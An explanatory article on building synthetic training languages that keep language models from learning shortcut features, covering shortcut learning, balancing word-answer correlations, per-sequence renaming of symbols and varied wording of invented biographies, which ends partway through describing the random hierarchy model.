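# Designing synthetic languages that deny models shortcut features

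## What a shortcut is and why researchers build artificial languages

In machine learning, a synthetic language is a set of training texts that a program generates using rules the designer knows completely. The texts may be strings of matched brackets, sums, or logic puzzles in stilted English. Researchers train language models on them to find out what the models can learn and how. They use these texts because they can control what is in them. In ordinary text, nobody can list every clue that might reveal an answer, so a model that answers correctly may have relied on clues that have little to do with the skill being tested.

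BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a well-documented case of a model relying on shortcuts. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested it on a task about everyday arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two further statements connects them. BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below people with no training for the task. Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. Much of this accuracy came from single words that helped predict the correct choice. For example, in 64% of the items only one of the two statements contains "not", and that statement is correct 61% of the time. Finally, they built a test set that also included a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct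 choice swapped, so that each cue word appeared equally often in correct and incorrect statements. BERT's best run fell to 53%, where chance is 50%.

Larger models still have this problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked four leading models of 2025 questions about images without giving them the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, a figure that includes lucky guesses. The paper also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, this model beat every leading model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

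The *target rule* is the computation the designer wants the model to learn. In BERT's case, it was judging whether a statement links a reason to a claim. A *shortcut feature* is a property of the input, such as the word "not", that predicts the answer in the training data but lies outside what the task should test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used a toy example to show why ordinary testing doesn't reveal which of the two a model has learned. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network could therefore classify the pictures equally well by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures made in the same way cannot reveal which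 of these three rules it learned.

An *out-of-distribution test* can reveal a shortcut. It uses problems drawn differently from the training problems but governed by the same target rule. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to new corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. They add that the test problems must have well-defined right answers, so replacing photographs with white noise would not be a valid test. Synthetic languages meet this condition easily because the program that generates the problems can also compute their answers.

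### Tokens, embeddings and next-token training

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, units from a fixed list that may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In next-token training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a sequence, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's numbers, including the embeddings, to make the actual next token more probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to the target rule. If "not" tends to come before one answer, the embedding of "not" will come to reflect that.

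In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on bracket strings, arithmetic expressions and a toy fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings the models then generated obeyed the grammar. Writing arithmetic with the operator first requires keeping count of how many expressions are still due, and the team knew this because they had written the grammar. They looked for that count inside the model, using a second network that splits internal activity into separate components. They found a component that was active exactly when one expression remained, but forcing it to other values did not change the model's output. With natural text, they would hardly have known what to look for or how the output should have changed.

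### The sampler, the solver and the writer

A program that produces a synthetic language has three parts. The *sampler* draws the underlying problems, the *solver* computes their answers, and the *writer* turns both into text. SimpleLogic, a family of logic problems from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), clearly has all three. Its sampler picks between 5 and 30 adjectives, makes some of them facts about Alice and links others with if-then rules. Its solver applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows, then checks whether a queried adjective is among the conclusions. Its writer fills a fixed template with sentences such as "If smart, evil." The template determines the *surface form*, which is one of the possible ways to write the same underlying content.

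Any of the three can leak the answer.

The sampler creates shortcuts through how often it draws different kinds of problems. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof, so problems with many rules are provable more often, and a model can beat guessing by counting the rules. Two samplers can also cover the same problems with different probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues found that this difference is enough to make a model that is nearly perfect on one sampler's problems fail on the other's. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, counted how often random sampling yields long proofs in problems of the same kind. The number fell exponentially with proof length, even when every problem had 30 propositions, 30 rules and 3 facts. A model that could follow only two steps of a proof would therefore score well on such a sample.

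Leaks in the solver are harder to notice. Vompa and Tammet wanted equal numbers of provable and unprovable problems at each level of difficulty. A provable query's difficulty is the number of rounds of rule application needed to derive it. An unprovable query is never derived, so earlier work had used the depth of a backward search from the query instead. Balancing on that measure left most unprovable problems shallow when worked forwards, so a model could use shallowness to predict "unprovable". Vompa and Tammet instead measured an unprovable query's difficulty by the round at which the rules stop yielding anything new.

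The computation itself may also be easier for some inputs. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), which work modulo 38, the answer correlates directly with one operand whenever that operand is 0, 2 or 19. For example, 19 times any whole number is 0 or 19 modulo 38. The models skipped intermediate steps more often on such problems throughout training.

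The order in which a writer presents facts, rules and premises can give a model a shortcut, so Vompa and Tammet shuffle them. Sentence patterns can also provide a shortcut, though a less obvious one. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took facts from Wikipedia, gave each type of fact (a person's birthplace, a work's genre) its own grammatical pattern, and trained the open model OLMo-2 further on the result. The version with 7 billion parameters completed 92% of the facts correctly in their own type's pattern, but only 51% in a pattern from another type. It was still right 90% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with antonyms, which destroyed the meaning but kept the pattern. In one example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". That example somewhat overstates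 the effect, since the 7-billion-parameter version was right only 22% of the time when random words filled the familiar pattern.

### Superficial and structural features

Vompa and Tammet sort shortcut features by how much computation they require. *Superficial* features are counts and the presence of particular words, which a model can compute by addition. *Structural* features take more computation because they depend on how the parts of a problem are connected. One example is the shape of the graph made by drawing arrows from a logic problem's premises to its conclusions.

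The distinction between the two kinds of feature is less clear than their names suggest. Vompa and Tammet classify the ratio of rules to facts as a structural feature, though it can be calculated from two counts. Proof depth is a clearer example because it can't be found by counting symbols. Either kind of feature can predict the answer. In data from one of their samplers, provability had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of rules and 0.44 with the ratio of rules to facts. With another sampler, the correlations were 0.28 and −0.14. A model that had learned to rely on the ratio in the first dataset would be biased toward the wrong answer in the second, even though the same logic applies to both.

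Word and count features are easier for a designer to detect than structural ones. A script can tabulate every word and every count against the answer, but someone has to think of a structural feature before measuring it.

### Why models pick up the cheaper rule first

When several rules fit the training data, a network tends to learn the easiest one. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule is easiest depends on the combination of architecture, training data, measure of error and optimisation procedure. Architecture can rule out a shortcut. For example, a convolutional network treats all positions in an image alike, so it could not have used the location of the stars and moons. The usual measure of error favours shortcuts because once a simple predictor works, little error remains to drive further learning. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimisation procedure, also favours simple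 functions. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that how these influences combine is poorly understood outside simple cases.

Part of the explanation needs no theory of networks. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) considers inputs made up of *d* yes-or-no features. There are 2^*d* such inputs, so few inputs in a random sample have a neighbour that differs in only one feature. With 30 features and 100,000 examples, fewer than one example in 300 has such a neighbour in the sample. The data therefore almost never show a small change reversing the answer, and a rule that ignores such changes can fit the data perfectly. A learner with any preference for simple rules will learn that one. Minimal pairs, which are pairs of problems that look almost identical but have opposite answers, provide the missing examples of small changes that matter.

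### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues also proposed a standard for data that would close off the cheapest rules. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the answer. With two possible answers this means

p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every *i*,

where *x*ᵢ is the presence of a given word and *y* is the answer. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, but a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and does not judge by that word. On their view the correlation reflects how people happen to write reviews, and a test of understanding should remove it.

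Real collections miss this standard, and collecting more data does not help. Suppose a collector starts from balanced material and throws out a share *r* of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". For every positive review with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the positive share of reviews containing it becomes 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.1, that is 52.6%. After 100 occurrences the excess is about half a standard error, too small to notice. After 10,000 it is more than five standard errors, large enough for a statistician to detect and a model to exploit. Gardner and colleagues ran this test on every word in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and found a very large number of violations, including ordinary words such as "for" and "near".

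They offer discarding examples as a rough model of human bias, but samplers for synthetic languages routinely do discard examples, including duplicates, contradictions and problems of the wrong depth. Every such filter can make some word appear more often with one answer.

To meet this standard, a designer counts how often each token, including names and connectives, occurs with each answer, and accepts no imbalance beyond chance. Gardner and colleagues calculate that when a designer makes new examples by editing old ones, the edits should reverse the answer about half the time. This figure applies to the edited examples alone, and it rests on independence assumptions that they call unrealistic for edits by people. If a designer instead always reverses the answer and keeps both versions, as Niven and Kao did, every word that survives the edit occurs once with each answer. The words that the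 edit adds or removes still need balancing.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words can still leave pairs of words that predict the answer. Suppose the training examples "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both answers, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". If pairs are balanced too, the same problem arises with triples, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn, because the target rule is itself a combination. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that natural data allows a workable level of balancing between these extremes. The designer of a synthetic language knows the target rule, and so can try to balance only the features that are simpler than it.

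Correlation is also an imperfect sign of harm. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) built a toy grammar in which a word can correlate with the answer without affecting it, and can affect the answer without correlating with it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks the answer usually depends on the suspicious word to some degree, so a model that ignored the word would be wrong too. Telling these cases apart in natural text takes judgement, but in a synthetic language the designer can change the word, run the solver again and see whether the answer changes. It is best to treat equal counts as a check that a language must pass, and to use the solver to determine what a model ought to attend to.

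### Two senses of carrying over

Almost everyone who studies examples like Alice's adjectives does so to understand natural-language models, which are trained mainly on text written by or for people. Work on synthetic languages can carry over to these models in two senses.

One question is whether a finding holds for models without the special training. Shaib and colleagues checked this by running their comparison on such models. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, with instructions reworded by synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% when the phrasing came from another task. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, scored 33% either way. There are reasons to expect such mixed results. For instance, Vompa and Tammet label each token with its logical role, such as premise or conclusion, which an ordinary model has to work out for itself.

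The other sense is whether training on artificial text improves natural-language models, for example through *pre-pretraining*, a short first phase on artificial sequences before ordinary training. This needs separate evidence, because a language that exposes a weakness shared by every natural-language model could still be useless as training material, and bracket strings might improve a model without revealing any of its weaknesses. The two aims can also conflict. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model should have defaults to fall back on, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, but a diagnostic language removes correlations of this kind.

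## Giving names no fixed meaning

BERT could learn what "not" tended to predict because the word had the same embedding in every training item. A designer can prevent this by making names arbitrary, to one of three degrees.

### Three grades of arbitrary naming

The mildest version uses invented words with fixed meanings, so that "dax" means red in every training text. Researchers rename things this way when they test pretrained models because it removes the associations the models already have with real words. Renaming changes nothing for a model trained from scratch, since the embeddings of "red" and "dax" both start as random numbers and either can represent the colour after enough training.

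A second level is to shuffle the token numbers. Each token's number identifies its row in the embedding table, and a program that builds its vocabulary category by category will give related words neighbouring numbers. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, shuffled the numbering once for each model they trained. Their language has four main categories of 40 words, three of which divide into smaller categories that determine which words can occur together. Shuffling removed the categories from the numbers, but each word stayed in its category throughout training, so the embeddings still came to record the categories, a process the study was designed to observe. In one model, the embeddings formed clusters for the main categories by step 24,000 and for the smallest ones by step 134,000.

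A token's number is only an index, so the order of the numbers seldom matters to a transformer, but it can matter if two tokens share a number. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used COGS, a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some tokens in the formulas had the same numbers as words in the sentences, and a model that received worked examples could have used the match to pair them. Lake and Baroni put the formulas in capitals, which gave the formula tokens their own numbers.

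The third grade is *per-sequence renaming*, which assigns names afresh in every training text. "Dax" may mean red in one text and "repeat three times" in the next, so a meaning stored in its embedding would usually be wrong. Each text must then contain enough examples to work out what its names mean. Renaming automatically gives names the balance that Gardner and colleagues call for, because in the long run every name fills every role equally often and no name is a better clue to the answer than any other. The presence of a name can still be an indirect clue if the number of names in a text predicts the answer, because texts with more names are more likely to contain any given one.

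### Changing what words mean in every episode

Lake and Baroni used renaming to answer a 1988 argument about neural networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and argued that nothing about neural networks explains why.

Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 *episodes*, each with its own miniature language. Four words name colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of neighbouring words. If "dax" means red and "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, "dax fep" stands for three red circles. The model receives up to 14 phrases with their translations and must translate new phrases. Its parameters don't change between test episodes, so it must infer the words' meanings from the examples. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a model is trained to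 learn new tasks.

People got 80.7% of the answers right on one task of this kind, while the best-trained model's most probable answers were all correct. The same kind of network, trained directly on the task's 14 examples with fixed meanings, got none of the new phrases right in any of ten runs. A larger comparison used SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself in the training data but in combinations in the test. The model got 99.27% of these combinations wrong when trained with fixed meanings, but only 0.22% wrong when the meanings of verbs and directions were reshuffled in every episode and examples in the input revealed them.

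Renaming didn't help with new structures. The model got every problem wrong on SCAN when the outputs had to be longer than in training, and on COGS for three kinds of new sentence structure.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the changing names had hidden a good deal of repetition between Lake and Baroni's training and validation episodes. When they ignored which words and colours were used, 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a combination of functions that had already occurred in training. Lake and Baroni had excluded grammars that only reordered a training grammar's rules, but they had checked for renamed copies only for the grammar they gave to people. Designers who vary names should therefore replace them with placeholders before deciding which problems count as new.

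Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that names still affected the answers. They tested a slight variant of one of Lake and Baroni's test phrases with many assignments of words to colours. The phrase uses one colour that the examples show only by itself. The model was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples narrowed the range across the six colours to between 41% and 76%. Evidently, a network may treat colours differently even when its training data treat them all alike. Lake and Baroni averaged their main results over 100 random assignments, which gives a fair mean but hides the spread, so both are worth reporting.

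The model also failed to learn functions that repeat a colour once or nine times, after training on functions that produced two to eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a model without functions of length four, and it could not reliably learn functions of that length. These failures mostly confirm a limit Lake and Baroni had acknowledged, that their method does not extend to episodes unlike those in training. The dependence on colour weakens their case more, because renaming was supposed to make colours interchangeable.

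### Symbols that never occurred in training

All these tests gave familiar words new meanings. A stricter test uses symbols that never appeared in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) works out mathematically when a model can pass this test.

In a *template task*, each template is a string of placeholders, such as αα or αβ, and has a label. Replacing the placeholders with symbols produces the data. If αα is labeled +1 and αβ is labeled −1, then AA and BB get +1, while AB and BC get −1. A model that has learned to check whether the two symbols match should label DD and DE correctly even if D and E never appeared in training.

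Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks, an older and simpler design, fail at this however much data they receive. Roughly, such a network compares two strings position by position. AA shares no symbol with BB or BC, so the comparison gives no reason to group AA with BB rather than with BC. Transformers also compare the symbols within a string, so they can detect that AA and BB each contain a match.

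For transformers they proved a positive result. With *n* training examples, the error on a string of unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

*C*√(log(1/*δ*)/*n*) + *C*√(1/*ρ*),

where *C* is a constant, *δ* governs how likely the bound is to fail, and *ρ* measures the diversity of names. To find *ρ*, take the symbol most likely to appear in some template's placeholders and divide 1 by its probability of appearing there. If 16 names are equally likely and a template has two placeholders, *ρ* is 8. With 1,600 names it is 800, and the second term is ten times smaller. More examples shrink only the first term, so the guarantee needs a large pool of names as well as a large dataset. (Spelling names with several tokens is one way to enlarge the pool.) The proof concerns a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer learns, so it is a guide to what matters and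 not a recipe for choosing the number of names.

The result changes when the answer is a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy a symbol they have never seen, because training on other symbols hardly moves the parameters in the direction that the new one needs. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, fixes this. A model that has worked out the answer may therefore still fail on wholly new names because it can't write them. Designers can avoid this problem by drawing the names for every text from one fixed pool, so that the model practises writing all of them.

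### In-Context Algebra

The theory shows that transformers can learn relations between symbols, but it doesn't describe what a fully trained one does. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trains transformers on a language whose symbols have no fixed meaning and examines how they find the answers.

The language is about groups. A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set, written *xy* = *z*. The operation is associative, so (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*). The set has an identity element, and combining it with any element leaves that element unchanged. Every element also has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The cyclic group C*ₙ* works like adding hours on a clock with *n* hours. The dihedral group D*ₙ* consists of the 2*n* rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with *n* sides, and its operation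 can give different results for *xy* and *yx*.

Todd and colleagues trained on the cyclic groups C₃ to C₁₀ and the dihedral groups D₃ to D₅, which have 76 elements between them, using only 16 tokens as names. To make a training sequence, the sampler draws one group and sometimes adds others, as long as the total stays within 16 elements. It then assigns each element its own token at random, for that sequence only. Finally, it draws 200 facts from the groups and writes them out, for example as "dc=c, cl=p". There are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 names to 16 elements, too many for a model to memorise.

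The renaming was complete except that one token never stood for the identity during training, which let the team test the model on an assignment it had not seen. Strictly speaking, this gave that token a lasting property.

The main model had four layers with eight attention heads each and was trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Its accuracy generally rose with the number of facts in the sequence, and it needed more facts for larger groups. For D₅, which has ten elements, it needed about 200 facts to reach near-perfect accuracy.

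The model also handled groups it had never seen. Of the five groups with eight elements, three were absent from training, and the model did about as well on those as on the other two. Todd and colleagues then removed some of the properties that define a group. A *quasigroup* need not be associative, but each element still occurs exactly once in every row and column of its multiplication table. On quasigroup problems that the model could not solve by copying an earlier fact, accuracy never passed 50%. A *magma* has an operation and no further rules, and on magmas accuracy fell almost to zero. The magma result is little evidence against the model, because the known products in a magma place no constraint on a missing one, so no method could work it out.

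The model's good results on *semigroups* are harder to explain. A semigroup must be associative but need not have an identity or inverses, and associativity was the property the model used worst. The semigroups in the test may have had other regularities.

### Renaming leaves copying

A group with ten elements has 100 facts. If the sampler draws them evenly, the last fact in a sequence of 200 has an 86% chance of being a repeat, and the last of 50 has a 39% chance. In Todd and colleagues' mixture of groups, copying an earlier fact answers about 90% of queries at 200 facts and about 45% at 50. Renaming prevents a model from storing answers in its embeddings, but it doesn't prevent copying, because a fact and its repetition use the same names within a sequence.

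On ordinary problems, a model that copies can look like one that does algebra, so Todd and colleagues tested the model on sequences in which neither the final fact nor its mirror image (*yx* for *xy*) occurs earlier. Accuracy on these problems stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The sampler can also make copying less useful during training by mixing several groups into one sequence, which reduces repetition. Todd and colleagues trained five models that differed only in how readily the sampler did this. With more mixing, the models had higher training error but tended to reach better accuracy on uncopyable problems, and sooner, so training error would have been a misleading way to choose among these languages.

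Renaming also leaves every count unchanged, so a model can still use counts as a shortcut. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) describes a task, LEGO, in which letters take new values in every problem. The model reads statements such as "a=+1; b=−a; c=+b" in random order and must give the value of each letter. The natural method is to follow the chain from its start, but models trained from scratch solved the last letter before almost all the others. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues suggest that the models counted the minus signs, since an even number makes the last letter +1 and an odd number makes it −1. In training that exposed this shortcut, the models did much worse on the letters in the middle of the chain whose answers they had not been given.

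### How the model solves what it cannot copy

Several methods can give the same answer to a random algebra problem, so Todd and colleagues built five test sets, each containing the facts that one method needs. They removed any earlier copy of the query from the last four sets, and also removed any copy with the terms in reverse order from the last three.

| Method | What the sequence contains | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
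|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | the same fact, with its answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | the fact with its two elements swapped | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | a fact that reveals one element of the query as the identity | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Associative composition | facts that give the answer when chained | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |
| Closure-based cancellation | all other facts with the same first or the same second element | 97% | 92% | 76% |

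In associative composition, if *gd* = *y*, *xg* = *f* and *fd* = *z*, then *xy* = *x*(*gd*) = (*xg*)*d* = *fd* = *z*. The model succeeded at this only about 60% of the time with 50 facts, and less often in longer sequences. Its performance on cancellation also worsened with length, a decline that isn't visible in the near-perfect overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a model has learned associativity. Two of the team's other models, one with four layers and one with eight, both scored 99.4% on uncopyable problems. On associative problems, the four-layer model scored 85.9% and the eight-layer model scored 51.6%.

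Todd and colleagues looked for the mechanisms by transplanting the activity of single attention heads from one sequence into another and measuring how the model's answer changed. One head did nearly all the copying. It finds the earlier fact and makes that fact's answer more probable. Transplanting its activity from a sequence with a copyable answer raised the probability of that answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08.

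When there is no exact copy, the same head uses the fact with the two elements swapped. This always gives the right answer in cyclic groups, because *xy* = *yx*. It is often wrong in dihedral groups, where the head favoured the correct answer only 32.5% of the time. Even though the names had no lasting meanings to exploit, the network learned a rule that works for most of its training groups and also applied it where it fails.

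Identity problems involve two heads. One raises the probability of both elements in the query, and the other lowers the probability of the element that earlier facts have shown to be the identity, which leaves the other element as the answer. When the team inserted a false fact that made an element look like the identity, the second head suppressed that element.

Closure-based cancellation finds the answer by elimination. In one of Todd and colleagues' examples, the query is "pe=" and the sequence contains "pf=p", "pp=e", "pn=f", "ee=n" and "ae=f". The names that occur together are p, e, f, a and n, so the answer must be one of these. In a group, combining p with different elements always gives different results, so the first three facts rule out p, e and f. The last two facts, which have e in second place, rule out n and f in the same way, leaving only a. Todd and colleagues found one part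 of the model's internal activity that represents the candidates and another that represents the eliminated names. Replacing the first with its counterpart from another sequence changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases.

Cancellation also worked outside groups. On quasigroup problems that elimination alone can solve, accuracy reached 100% with around 50 facts. The method evidently depends on the property it uses, not on the kind of structure the model saw in training.

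These methods account for most of what the model does. Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each and ran the programs in turn on problems that ruled out both kinds of copying. Averaged over sequence lengths, identity recognition solved 28.7% of the problems, cancellation another 39.1% and associative composition another 16.9%, for a total of 84.7%. The model solved 87.3%. The 2.6-point gap probably understates what remains unexplained, because the total counts every problem the associative composition program solved, and the model often fails at associative composition.

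### Why fixed numbers lead to a different solution

When every number keeps its own token, small transformers trained on modular arithmetic tend to find a geometric solution, according to earlier work described by Todd and colleagues. The embeddings arrange the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. In arithmetic modulo 12, for instance, 5 lies at 150 degrees and 9 at 270. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same direction as 60 degrees, where 2 lies. Researchers describe such solutions in terms of Fourier analysis because the coordinates are sines and cosines.

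Renaming the tokens in each sequence rules this out, because a token that stands for 5 in one sequence and 9 in the next cannot have a permanent place on the circle. Todd and colleagues conclude that the strategy a transformer learns depends on the structure of the task. Evidence that models add by rotation is therefore limited to numbers with fixed tokens, and evidence that they work by elimination is limited to names that get their meaning from the context.

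Natural-language models have to deal with both fixed meanings and meanings that depend on context. Todd and colleagues cite several studies that found periodic patterns in the number embeddings of pretrained models, so the fixed setting is probably the better guide for numerals. The renamed setting is closer to algebra or computer code, where the text defines what each variable means.

The two settings differ in more than naming, since the earlier models typically worked with one kind of arithmetic and had no list of facts to consult. Fixed tokens also don't always produce circles. Todd and colleagues mention language models that were fine-tuned on arithmetic and relied on symbolic patterns. Training the same network on the same sequences, once with a fixed map and once with a random one, would isolate the effect of naming.

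### What renaming costs

Renamed texts have to be long because a model can learn what the names mean only from the text itself. Todd and colleagues use sequences of about 1,000 tokens to describe at most 16 elements. In COGS, a query and its examples could total about 1,500 tokens, and the computation in a transformer's attention layers grows with the square of the length. Lake and Baroni therefore had the network process the query with each example separately. They also had to choose the examples so that every renamed word appeared in at least one.

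Giving names no fixed meaning also makes learning harder. Todd and colleagues' model reached 13% accuracy on uncopyable problems with an internal width of 128 numbers per token, 61% with 256, and 97% with 512. A small model may therefore fail on a renamed language because of its size, in which case the failure is little evidence about the target rule. The main model usually needed 30,000 to 75,000 training steps of 128 sequences each, or roughly 4 to 10 billion tokens, to learn about groups of at most ten elements.

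Lake and Baroni needed two training aids. They included the worked examples among the queries, so that the model was trained to copy as well as to do the harder task. For SCAN and COGS, they also kept the original names in 5% of episodes, because perfectly balanced names create symmetries that can slow learning. Keeping these names gives each word a slight lasting meaning, so a designer who does this should check whether the model relies on that meaning.

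Full renaming makes it impossible to study knowledge that a model stores in its parameters. Researchers could not use such a language to study how a model stores a person's birthplace, or to watch word categories form, as Wang and colleagues did. A designer can compromise by renaming only some of the words. In SCAN, Lake and Baroni reshuffled verbs and directions but kept the meanings of words such as "twice" and "and" fixed, so the model could store them. The embeddings of those fixed words can also store any shortcut the words provide, so the designer still needs to balance their frequencies. Symbol tuning, which trains natural-language models on tasks with arbitrary labels, is another form of partial renaming.

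## Writing the same content in several ways

A designer who wants to study stored facts has to keep names fixed but can still vary the wording. When each fact appears in only one wording, a model can learn to reproduce the sentence without storing the fact in a way it can use elsewhere. It may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in.

### A hundred thousand invented biographies

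Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this problem with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Their sampler gives each person a unique full name and independently draws a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The sixth attribute, the person's work city, is the city where the employer has its headquarters. The writer produces one sentence per attribute, choosing among 46 to 52 templates. For a birth city, it might write "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" or "She originated from Princeton, NJ".

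In the basic version, each person has one biography, its six sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li varied this in three ways: they wrote several biographies per person with newly drawn templates, shuffled the sentences, and replaced the pronouns with the full name.

They trained a 124-million-parameter transformer on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. The test questions were about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

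| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five rewrites, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five shuffles of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five rewrites, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Even 9.7% overstates how well the model did with the basic version. It got 33% of birth dates right because the birth date always came right after the name, and always answering "New York" for the city of work would score 13.7%. Those two scores would account for nearly 8 of the 9.7 points. The model had memorised the text, because when it reached an attribute in a biography, it predicted the first token correctly more than 99% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

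In these results, sentence order mattered more than templates, which designers tend to focus on when they want variety. Five shuffles of the same sentences did much better than five rewrites in a fixed order.

### Where the model stores an attribute

Allen-Zhu and Li then looked for where the model held each attribute. They froze the model and trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from its internal activity at six points in a biography, each just before one of the attributes.

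With the basic biographies, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time at the earlier points, but nearly 100% of the time just before the employer appeared. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before it, including the birth date, university and major. This works for next-token training because those words always precede that employer. But a question contains only the name, so the model cannot retrieve the answer in the same way.

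With five shuffled rewrites, the classifiers predicted all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, before the biography had mentioned any of them. Once the sentences move around, the name is the only thing that reliably precedes every attribute, and the model associates the attributes with it. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with a second set of classifiers, given only the name. Across versions of the data, the accuracy of these classifiers closely tracked the share of questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly.

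Repeating the full name had a similar but weaker effect. With one biography per person, it raised accuracy for the employer at the earlier points from about 2% to more than 50%.

The order of facts has to vary across the biographies of each person. Shuffling a single biography lowered accuracy to 4.4%, probably because each person still had only one fixed text and the birth date no longer had a fixed place next to the name. In another version, the order of three pairs of facts varied, but the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. The model then predicted the second fact in a pair much better after it had seen the first. Shuffling paragraphs but keeping the sentences inside them in order should have the same effect.

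### Varying some facts but not others

Only some facts need several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of another 100,000 people to the training data, with five shuffled rewrites per person, and fine-tuned the model on questions about these people only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Apparently the model learned to attach attributes to names from the people with several biographies, then did so for everyone. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format.

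The results also depend on when the model sees the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into the first phase of training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. It learned the first half's attributes largely from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. A designer who wants to know what a model can learn from statements alone should keep questions out of the first phase.

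Rewording does not fix every failure. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models could identify a person from the person's attributes. Accuracy was close to zero however they trained the models, unless the training texts gave the attributes before the name. The standard biographies all begin with the name, so even 50 templates per sentence never supply the reverse order. If a test will ask for the name given the attributes, some templates need to put the attributes first. The paper also found that even models that could give everyone's birth month did poorly at classifying it as odd or even unless they first wrote the month down.

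### Synonyms in the random hierarchy model

The biographies show that variety helps, but they give no formula for how much data a model needs to learn that different strings mean the same thing. The *random hierarchy model* does. It is a family of artificial grammars introduced by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, and five numbers define it:

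- *n*c, the number of class labels, one of which is the answer to each problem
- *v*, the number of symbols available at each level
- *m*, the number of strings that can replace each label or symbol
- *s*, the length of each of those strings
- *L*, the number of levels

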